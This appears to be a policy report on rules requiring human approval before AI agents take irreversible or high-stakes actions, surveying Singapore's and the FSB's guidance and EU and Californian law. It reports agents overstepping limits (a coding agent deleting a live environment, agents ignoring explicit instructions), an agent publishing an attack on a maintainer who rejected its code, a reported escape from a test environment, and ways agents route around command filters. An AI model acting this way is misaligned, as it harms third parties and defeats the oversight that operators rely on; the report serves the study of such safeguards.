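# Requiring human approval of AI agent actions according to their reversibility and stakes

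## What is an action-based approval rule, and why do people propose one?

An action-based approval rule requires an AI agent to get a person's consent before it takes certain kinds of action, such as paying out more than a set amount, permanently deleting data or writing to someone outside the organisation. The rule's trigger, meaning the condition that makes a person's involvement compulsory, depends on what the agent is about to do, so the same rule applies to a hospital's agent and a shoe shop's. Existing AI law mostly bases the trigger on the system's intended use or sector, or on a decision's effect on a person, such as a dismissal or a refusal of credit. Some regulators, such as Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, already recommend approval by type of action but do not require it (*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

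### How a checkpoint interrupts an agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by acting through software tools. A chatbot can draft a payment instruction; an agent can send it to the bank. Each request that the agent makes to another program, whether to read a file, send an email or make a payment, is a tool call. Between the model and the tools sits a program that engineers call the harness. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe how the parts work together in agents that run on a user's own computer. Applied to a firm that wants its invoices paid, the cycle runs like this:

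1. An employee gives the agent a goal: pay this month's suppliers.
2. The harness passes the goal to the model, along with a description of the tools available.
3. The model produces a tool call, for example a request to pay 1,450 euros to a named account. So far this is only text, and no money has moved.
4. The harness compares the call with its permission settings. It runs a harmless call at once. If the settings demand approval, it holds the call and shows it to a person. This is the approval checkpoint.
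5. If the person approves, the harness carries out the call. If the person refuses, it does not.
6. The harness reports the result to the model, which produces the next call, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the task is finished or somebody ends the session.

The checkpoint belongs in step 4, in ordinary software. A deployer (the organisation or person using the agent) could instead write "always ask before you pay" into the model's instructions, but that is a much weaker safeguard. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 56 of them the model had failed to follow an explicit instruction. In some cases the model acknowledged the instruction and went ahead anyway. In others, the harness had cut the instruction from the model's working text while shortening a long session.

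Many products already contain such checkpoints. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes settings that let a user always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but ask to approve each invitation before it is sent. A compulsory rule would, in practice, remove the "always allow" setting for the listed actions.

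A person can supervise an agent by approving its actions beforehand, by watching it work and interrupting it, or by reviewing the records afterwards. Interruption helps only if the person can react before the harm is done, and a transfer or a deletion may take less than a second. Review afterwards suits edits for which an older version exists. If a confidential file has gone to the wrong customer, review mostly helps the firm work out whom to contact. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) similarly argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that a stop button is of limited use once an agent has placed orders or executed transactions, because there may be no safe state to return to. Some people therefore propose reserving prior approval for actions whose harm cannot be repaired by later supervision.

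### Reversibility and stakes

Proposals usually select the actions that need human approval by their reversibility and stakes, which are easy to confuse. Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can restore the state before the action. Stakes are the size of the harm if the action is wrong, including harm to third parties.

Office work includes all four combinations of reversibility and stakes. Moving an internal meeting is reversible and the stakes are low. Permanently emptying a spam folder is irreversible, but the stakes are almost always just as low. Moving 200,000 euros between two of a firm's own accounts is reversible, since the firm can move the money back the same afternoon, but the stakes are high if payroll runs before then. Sending the same sum to a fraudster's account is high-stakes and usually irreversible.

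An agent would need approval to empty the spam folder if a rule covered every irreversible action. If the rule covered only actions that are both irreversible and high-stakes, the payroll mistake would go through without approval because it can be reversed. It therefore matters a good deal whether a text joins the two conditions with "and" or with "or". IMDA uses "or".

Consider a hypothetical wholesaler whose agent handles stock, orders and suppliers' invoices, and makes 1,000 tool calls a day. An approval rule might require a human to approve payments above 1,000 euros, messages to recipients the firm has never written to, and all permanent deletions.

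| Type of tool call | Calls per day | Calls that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reads (stock levels, invoices, emails) | 880 | 0 |
| Edits that staff can undo | 80 | 0 |
| Messages to outsiders | 25 | 5 (new recipients) |
| Payments | 12 | 3 (above 1,000 euros) |
| Permanent deletions | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 11 |

The invented proportions are not absurd, though they lean towards risky actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents appeared irreversible, a category that included emails to customers. By that definition, the wholesaler's messages and deletions make up 2.8% of its agent's actions, and adding payments would bring the share to 4%. But software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample, and an agent that writes to customers and pays suppliers should take irreversible actions more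 often. The 0.8% figure is also uncertain, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic saw each one in isolation, without the systems its customers had built around it.

### What has gone wrong so far

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed, according to a *Financial Times* (2026) story summarised by The Decoder. Employees told the newspaper that the company's AI tools received the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

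Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February 2026. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. Gardhouse and Oueslati call the event a regional outage of AWS, which goes well beyond what Amazon acknowledges. The rebuttal does not mention the deletion. Amazon had separately told the *Financial Times* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before any action, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

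A checkpoint existed, but a permission setting seems to have made it ineffective. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones that serve customers. That looks like an endorsement of review by a second person, though the wording suggests a check on who gets access more than a check on each deletion. The service came back after 13 hours, so a rule that covered only irreversible deletions might have missed this case, the best-known deletion by an agent.

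In the second incident, an AI agent published a blog article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explained that coding agents had flooded projects like his with poor contributions, so matplotlib had begun requiring a person who could demonstrate an understanding of any new code. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for autonomous assistants, proposed a minor speed improvement from an account named MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to its article, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted at the time.

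Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but left open whether its deployer had told it to retaliate against critics. The deployer then came forward anonymously. The Decoder reported that he called the project a social experiment, apologised, and claimed that he had neither commissioned the article nor read it before publication. Shambaugh pointed out that the deployer did not explain why he kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

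Nobody can verify an anonymous man's claim that he is innocent. If it is true, requiring his approval before publication would have shown him the article before anyone else saw it, but if it is false, he would have approved it. An approval rule guards against accidents and inattention but does little to stop a deployer who wants the harm.

These two anecdotes are famous because they were strange. The collection by Zhong and colleagues is broader, with 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, of which 207 describe confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Of these, 44% involved overwriting and 39% involved deletion. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. These figures don't give a failure rate per task, because people post about disasters and not about tasks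 that go well, but they do show that permanent loss is common when things go wrong.

Payments are harder to illustrate. Anthropic found agents in its traffic that appeared to place cryptocurrency trades for profit, but it could not determine whether any of the trades took place.

### The case for compulsion

Many deployers already keep the checkpoints switched on by choice, but the argument for a legal duty is that competition may lead them to stop. An approval takes an employee's time and delays the agent, while part of the harm it prevents would have fallen on somebody else, as the harm from the article fell on Shambaugh. A firm that drops the check works faster and more cheaply than rivals that keep it. This gives the rivals a reason to drop theirs, even if they would all prefer a market in which everybody checks. A rule that binds every firm removes that reason. Limiting the rule to certain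 actions is meant to keep the burden tolerable. The wholesaler would face 11 requests a day instead of 1,000, and its staff would run less risk of approval fatigue, the decline in care that follows from many requests, most of them harmless.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Voluntary checks do loosen. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But Anthropic interprets the change as growing trust, and the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users). The figures don't measure the effect of competition.

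Fortune (2026) reported on 12 March that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a single week, while the company was pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools. Internal documents at first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but that reference disappeared before the meeting called to discuss them. Six days later, Fortune (2026) reported Amazon's position that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Even if AI did contribute, pushing engineers to use a tool is not the same as pushing them to stop checking it. Amazon also tightened its checks without being legally required to, though supporters of a legal requirement can fairly reply that it did so only after the December outage.

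### The main objection

The most serious doubt about such a rule is that it may be hard to write and harder to enforce. "Permanent deletion", for example, is difficult to define precisely in software. Many harnesses try to catch dangerous commands by matching their text against a list, and Microsoft's Copilot for the VS Code editor ships 122 such rules in about 5,600 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues found that these filters fail in two ways. First, an agent that cannot use the standard delete command can get the same result through several other commands or a line of Python. Second, an innocent-looking command can have very different effects depending on its context. An instruction to build a program may trigger a malicious component that reads the user's secret keys, while the approval prompt shows only the build instruction.

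They propose controlling effects instead of commands. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them, which makes many deletions reversible and so takes them out of the difficult category. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. These results are encouraging, but the approach is limited to files, because a file system can't undo a sent email or a bank transfer.

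Enforcement is a separate problem because some agents are hard to trace to an owner. A regulator can ask Amazon for its records, but the man behind MJ Rathbun ran his agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. He became known only because he chose to write in, and he did not give his name. To address this problem, Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable, trace them to an owner, and hold the owner liable.

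## Who has recommended human approval by type of action since 2023?

The AI developer OpenAI proposed requiring approval by type of action in December 2023, before any regulator did. Researchers took up related questions in 2025, and in 2026 IMDA and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, recommended such approval in non-binding guidance. The proposals usually use payments as an example, but they let each firm choose the amount above which a person must approve a payment. The finance industry would like firms to keep making that choice.

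### The first proposals

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI suggested restricting what an agent can do and making it ask the user before certain actions. Their example was a large, irreversible financial transaction, which they thought too important to delegate if there was even a small chance of a mistake. This trigger is narrow because the transaction has to be both large and irreversible. They also anticipated approval fatigue.

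Two publications from 2025 dealt with neighbouring questions. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published a report on detecting agents' failures while they are still at work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, classified agents by the role they leave to the user. IMDA drew on both. It refers firms to the Partnership on AI for further examples of when to involve a person, and it turned the Knight Institute's scale into four levels of human involvement:

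| Level | When a person must approve |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions later |

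A rule based on the type of action belongs in the middle two rows. For payments, those rows differ only in the threshold for approval. A firm is collaborating with its agent if it requires approval for every payment, and letting the agent operate if it requires approval only for large ones.

### Singapore's four kinds of checkpoint

IMDA published the first version of its framework in January 2026. It released version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated the framework again on 5 June. The framework addresses any organisation in any sector that wants to deploy agents, whether it builds or buys them. This makes it the closest existing text to a general action-based rule.

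IMDA starts from the view that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It therefore advises organisations to define the points at which an agent must stop for approval, and suggests four kinds:

- High-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, final decisions in fields like healthcare or law, and actions that may trigger liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.
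- Atypical behaviour, for example when an agent opens a database outside its work or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Boundaries that users define for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

The irreversible kind is the easiest to apply, but it also requires the most approvals if a firm takes it literally. The hypothetical wholesaler's staff would face 40 requests a day instead of 11, because small payments and messages to familiar recipients would need approval too. IMDA doesn't insist on the literal reading, since it offers these kinds of action as examples and elsewhere describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. A firm that checks every payment and a firm that checks only those above 50,000 euros can therefore both claim to follow the framework.

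The high-stakes kind mixes several triggers. Editing sensitive data is a type of action, but a final decision in healthcare is high-stakes because of the field and the person affected, as under the system-based and decision-based triggers of existing law. "Actions that may trigger liability" is even harder to apply, because almost anything a business does with outsiders, including quoting a price, may trigger liability. An engineer can't write a reliable test for that, so somebody has to translate it into a list of specific tool calls first.

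The atypical behaviour category covers cases that no list would catch. A payment of 900 euros falls below the wholesaler's threshold, but a person should review it if the agent has never paid that account before and the invoice arrived an hour ago. This makes approval harder to predict, because the same tool call may go through on Monday and be stopped on Tuesday, and a newly deployed agent has no history to compare it with. IMDA's delivery route is the only example in the four categories with a figure, a ratio that a firm can calculate from its own records.

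Users can loosen checks as well as add them, although IMDA presents user-defined boundaries as going beyond those that the organisation sets. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, contributed a case study on its coding agent, CodeBuddy, which lets each user or organisation choose more permissive settings for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site. Tencent allows this because too many alerts tire people. A voluntary framework can easily accommodate such choices, but a compulsory rule would have to specify which settings users may relax, or the exception would make the rule ineffective.

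### What the person sees

IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and clear, without long logs or raw data, and that they state the risk of the action. It says a confidence score may help, although the score is of doubtful use if it comes from the same model that proposed the action.

For a simple request, such as access to a database, the reviewer approves or rejects. If the agent proposes a whole plan, letting the reviewer edit it before work starts may be more useful. For high-risk actions, a firm can require the reviewer to give a written justification before approving or rejecting. Requiring one in both cases is sensible, because reviewers who had to explain only rejections would have an incentive to approve.

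CodeBuddy puts this into practice by letting its agent read files freely but requiring approval to change them, run commands or fetch something from the internet. When a command is complicated, the agent also explains it in plain language. For a command that backs up a database, for example, it tells the user that it will make a compressed copy, where it will save the copy, and that the original will not change.

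In Tencent's CodeBuddy, a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a command can be permanent for a project. A bound approval, by contrast, covers only the exact action shown to the approver, including its amount, recipient and content. Permanent approval is risky because, as Zhong and colleagues found, a command's effects depend on its context. To address this risk, CodeBuddy monitors approved commands for suspicious variations. If a user has approved a command that fetches documentation and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again, provided the monitor detects the change.

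Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has a person approve the limits of a whole job instead of each payment. Its agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, which expense limits apply and how much it may transfer in total. The cap on the total is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and records the attempt. This works for payroll because the total is predictable, but it would be harder for the wholesaler, whose invoices vary. The cap limits only the size of a loss, so by itself it wouldn't stop a transfer of the right amount to the wrong account.

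IMDA's most consequential advice may come near the end of its guidance on oversight. It says the system should refuse by default if a supervisor is unreachable, or if the agent attempts a new kind of action for which the firm has no approval policy. This default matters because any list of dangerous actions is incomplete. Suppose the wholesaler's software supplier adds a tool for changing suppliers' bank details. If the firm required approval only for payments, messages and deletions, the agent could use the new tool at once. Under IMDA's default, it couldn't do so until somebody had decided whether the action needs approval. The drawback is that work stops whenever the approver is asleep or on holiday, which some firms will find intolerable for urgent tasks.

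### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final guidance

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft of 10 June, was probably the first official text to mention approval for large transactions by financial firms' agents in these terms. It sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions. Under the tenth, human oversight should suit the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI.

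At this level the FSB is sorting whole uses of AI, much as existing law does. Its definition of "human-in-the-loop" is also broader than the phrase may suggest: a person approves all of the AI's decisions, as might suit health insurance claims. The action-based part comes further down, in a list of steps for generative AI and agents. One step is to define which actions an agent may never take and which need approval, with high-risk actions and departures from the agent's original scope as the examples. Another concerns agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money. Here the FSB listed:

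- human approval or dual authorisation, which normally means sign-off by two people, for transactions "above a certain value";
- restrictions on the agent's direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment;
- audit trails of the agent's transactions.

The restriction on direct access is much stricter than the threshold because it involves a person in every payment, however small. The FSB did not choose between them, set a value for the threshold, or say whether it applies to each transaction or to a day's total. That last detail matters a great deal if an agent can split a large payment into small ones. The FSB presented the whole list as steps that financial institutions take, so the passage reads as a description of good practice as much as a recommendation.

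The public could comment until 22 July. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists respondents including the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks, the AI Standards Lab and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The FSB published the final guidance on 15 October. According to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, the FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of the comments, financial institutions' growing interest in the technology, and its distinct risks and controls. CNA also mentioned the July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident had heightened policymakers' concerns, but CNA did not report it as one of the FSB's reasons for the revision.

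In its revision, the FSB reportedly now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It has also reportedly withdrawn its suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

The June draft already included approval for high-risk actions, as one item among many. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report on the final text, describes the general practice on human oversight in almost the same terms as the draft. The main change therefore seems to be one of emphasis, because the FSB now presents setting a clear trigger as something it expects of firms that use agents. The word "clear" matters too, since a firm that only tells staff to watch for risky actions has not set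 a clear trigger. The press reports do not mention the draft's example of transactions above a certain value, but they are short, so the omission is weak evidence that the FSB removed it.

The withdrawal of "synthetic employees" could be more useful than it looks. Banks commonly set employees' spending or signing limits based on seniority and experience. If an agent counts as an employee, the obvious limit to give it is that of the person whose work it takes over. Amazon employees say the company's AI tools got their permissions in much this way. The FSB now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It adds, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A limit that suited an agent when it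 was set may therefore be wrong a few months later.

None of this is binding. Under the FSB's charter, its decisions create no legal rights or obligations, and the FSB described the draft as a menu of practices that was not intended to set an international standard or a prescriptive approach. However, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden predicted that the practices would probably influence how supervisors work, and advised financial institutions to compare their own controls with them. A bank may then have to explain to its national supervisor why it has no approval triggers, even though no law requires them.

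### Scientists and the British regulator

Singapore also organised an international meeting of AI safety researchers in May 2026. The resulting Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including human oversight, interruptibility and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

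The Consensus has no legal force, and its contributors describe it as a scientific agreement on research priorities, not a policy document. It supports the general case for obligations more than any particular list of actions. Bengio and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and conclude that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are held more accountable. The same reasoning plausibly extends to deployers, who can switch off an existing approval step.

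Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has also named types of action, but to identify when firms may need its authorisation. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. A firm whose agent does these things must work out which of the activities require FCA authorisation, since carrying on regulated financial business without it is illegal in Britain. Under this requirement alone, an authorised firm's agent could move money without anyone approving the transfers.

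The FCA may go further. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that it plans to develop a framework for agentic finance with industry, other regulators and AI developers, covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Approval limits would probably fit under delegated authority. The FCA is not asking for new powers over AI. Such limits may be less urgent than the word "agent" implies. In a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out. Those firms may not represent the whole sector, but an approval threshold for payments would affect few such agents today.

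The main recommendations on human approval and oversight compare as follows:

| Author | Date | Actions that trigger approval | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Shavit and colleagues) | December 2023 | Actions too important to delegate, such as large irreversible transactions | Developers, deployers and users of agents | None (company paper) |
| IMDA | January 2026; version 1.5 in May 2026 | High-stakes, irreversible, atypical or user-defined | Organisations deploying agents, in any sector | Voluntary guidance |
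| FSB, draft | 10 June 2026 | High-risk actions, steps outside the agent's scope, transactions above a certain value | Financial institutions | Non-binding draft |
| Bengio and colleagues | July 2026 | Human oversight is one of ten general principles | Researchers, developers, deployers and policymakers | None (scientific consensus) |
| FSB, final guidance | 15 October 2026 | Clear, risk-based triggers that firms set themselves | Financial institutions | Non-binding guidance |

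### Principles or numbers?

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) represents large financial firms through its member associations in Europe, Asia and North America. In its response to the FSB's draft, it generally supported the practices but asked the FSB to keep them principles-based. It was particularly worried that supervisors would turn examples and case studies into requirements. It also asked the FSB to avoid wording that might suggest human oversight is always needed.

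GFMA's argument is partly about wasted effort. For low-risk uses and internal productivity tools, it thinks automated controls, alerts, comparison with other models and independent testing may be effective, and easier to sustain than manual reviews that add no value. This is a good argument against having a person approve everything, but a much weaker one against requiring approval only for certain actions, which would exempt low-risk work. IMDA holds much the same view of blanket oversight but still recommends checkpoints.

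GFMA's point about inconsistent rules is more relevant to thresholds. Its members already see regulators in different places disagree on matters as basic as definitions. If one country required approval for payments above 10,000 euros and another for payments above 50,000, an international bank would have to configure its agents separately for each country or apply the lower limit everywhere. A bank that uses several AI suppliers may also have to build the same checkpoint several times, because suppliers often have their own safety controls, audit logs and control interfaces.

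GFMA also objects to the assumption that a process becomes riskier simply because AI supports it or takes it over. Banks have long used ordinary software to send payments without a person approving each one, so requiring approval when an agent sends the same payment needs a justification. Ordinary payment software follows fixed instructions, while an agent chooses its own steps and may misunderstand the goal. This difference justifies requiring approval when the agent decides whom to pay or how much, but hardly when it only starts a standing order that a person has already set up.

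The argument for precise rules is that people can check whether they were followed. Some respondents to the FSB's consultation wanted its practices to be easier to test, or a sharper distinction between AI that produces text or predictions and AI that can act. Suppose a bank's policy requires approval for "high-risk actions" and its agent refunds 40,000 euros to the wrong customer without approval. If the supervisor objects, the bank can reply that it considered refunds to existing customers routine. Nothing in the policy would prove it wrong, and it could give the same reply for almost any amount. If the policy had required approval above 10,000 euros, the supervisor would need only the payment log and the record of approvals to check compliance.

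A single legal limit would not suit every firm, though, because ten thousand euros is trivial for an investment bank but could be a month's income for a small shop. A compromise would be to require each firm to set its own limit in writing before the agent starts work, and to keep to it. The FSB's final guidance leans toward this approach, and Terminal 3 already does something similar by declaring a ceiling before each payroll run. An outsider could then check whether a firm kept to its limit but not whether the limit was sensible, so a bank could set a limit of five million euros and still comply.

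Supervisors examine banks regularly and can question internal limits such as the five million, and the FCA expects senior managers to answer personally for AI systems. The industry's preference for principles is therefore fairly reasonable within finance, but it is a poor model for a rule that also covers shoe shops and wholesalers, which have no supervisor to review the thresholds they pick. A general rule would probably need at least a legal maximum for those thresholds, even if firms could choose a lower figure.

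## What triggers human oversight in existing AI law?

The triggers in existing AI law depend on a system's purpose or a decision's effect on a person, so they rarely delay a particular action by an agent. Nothing in the EU's AI Act, its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or California's new law on dismissals would make the hypothetical wholesaler's agent stop before paying 40,000 euros to the wrong account. American policy on nuclear weapons does have a trigger that depends only on the action, but it covers little more than one action.

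### How the AI Act classifies a system

Under the AI Act, the human oversight duty depends on the type of system and applies only to those that count as high-risk under Article 6. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. AI that keeps a lift from moving with its doors open would plausibly qualify. Article 6(2) covers systems whose intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list of uses within those areas is exhaustive. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission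 took comments on them until 23 July.

The wholesaler's agent seems to fit neither route. Annex III doesn't list handling stock, orders or invoices. The agent isn't a safety component either, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes software that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which is the use that its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, classifies the system itself before the first customer uses it, under the supervision of national authorities. If the provider presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission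 would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not exclude a high-risk use that the advertising promotes. The wholesaler's agent could therefore be high-risk because its supplier also promotes it for recruitment, even though the wholesaler has only used it for invoices.

The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so a provider can't make a high-risk system low-risk just by adding a human approval step. Under an action-based rule, a firm complies by adding that step.

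Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt some Annex III systems if they do only one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for a later assessment. Software that sorts school applications by grade level could qualify, but not software that scores the applicants. The exemption is never available for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate traits such as a person's reliability or performance at work. The Commission would also assess the linked parts of an agent as a whole if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a recruitment agent into ten modules that each seem low-risk.

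### What Article 14 requires, and when

Once a system is high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it sufficiently;
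- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires anyone to approve an action beforehand. A recruitment agent could work without approvals, provided that a competent person could follow its work and stop it. The measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context, which gives providers wide discretion and makes compliance hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Experiments are needed to show whether a person would press a stop button in time, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

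Providers don't have to comply with any of this yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product route, because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how this exemption would apply to an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model several times a year.

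### A two-person check inside the Act

Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them may be the system's operator. For example, if a football stadium lawfully uses such a system to enforce bans, a steward can't turn a fan away because of a match until two people have each checked it. The Act's recitals justify this requirement by the serious consequences of a wrong match.

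This works much like an action-based trigger. The check comes between the software's output and the next step, applies however confident the software is, and isn't required if nobody intends to act on the match. Unlike with an action-based trigger, the type of action doesn't matter. Refusing the fan entry and calling the police both require two confirmations, and on a literal reading, so does asking the fan for identification. The check also applies only because Annex III lists this kind of system.

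The two-person rule has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are probably among the main users of the technology, so the Act's strictest check may be missing in the cases where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. Still, the provision shows that EU legislators were willing to hold up an action until people approved it, at least where they could define the trigger precisely.

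### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, is triggered by certain kinds of decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The recitals mention the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The technology hardly matters, so even a simple formula that rejects applicants could trigger Article 22.

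A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The human therefore intervenes only after the decision, and only on request. This is useful to someone whose loan application a bank has refused, because the bank can still lend the money later, but it would be much less useful after a database has been deleted.

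The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder for firms to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm whatever the software produces. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and passes this score to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender usually can't give one and the agency would have no duty to.

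The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so its effect inside a single firm is less certain. But its reasoning suggests that having a person click "approve" may not be enough to satisfy Article 22. If an agent ranks job applicants and a manager nearly always follows the ranking, a court could find that the ranking was the decision.

California's No Robo Bosses Act (Senate Bill 947) sets two tiers of rules for employers who use automated systems to discipline or dismiss employees. It became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first such law in the United States. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions, according to his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Employers who rely "primarily" on one may go ahead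 but have additional duties, a distinction that CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) also draws. According to Allwork.Space, the bill's August text requires a human reviewer to independently investigate and corroborate the decision, using material such as managers' evaluations and personnel records.

That demands much more than approving a proposal on a screen. The employee must also receive a written notice afterwards and can request a description of the personal data that the system primarily used, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). But the final version of the law covers only discipline and termination of employees, while earlier versions also covered "deactivation", the usual term for cutting a gig worker off from an app. A union can also waive the law's protections in a collective agreement. The word "primarily"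 will cause disputes too, since an employer can usually point to some other reason for a dismissal.

### Nuclear weapons

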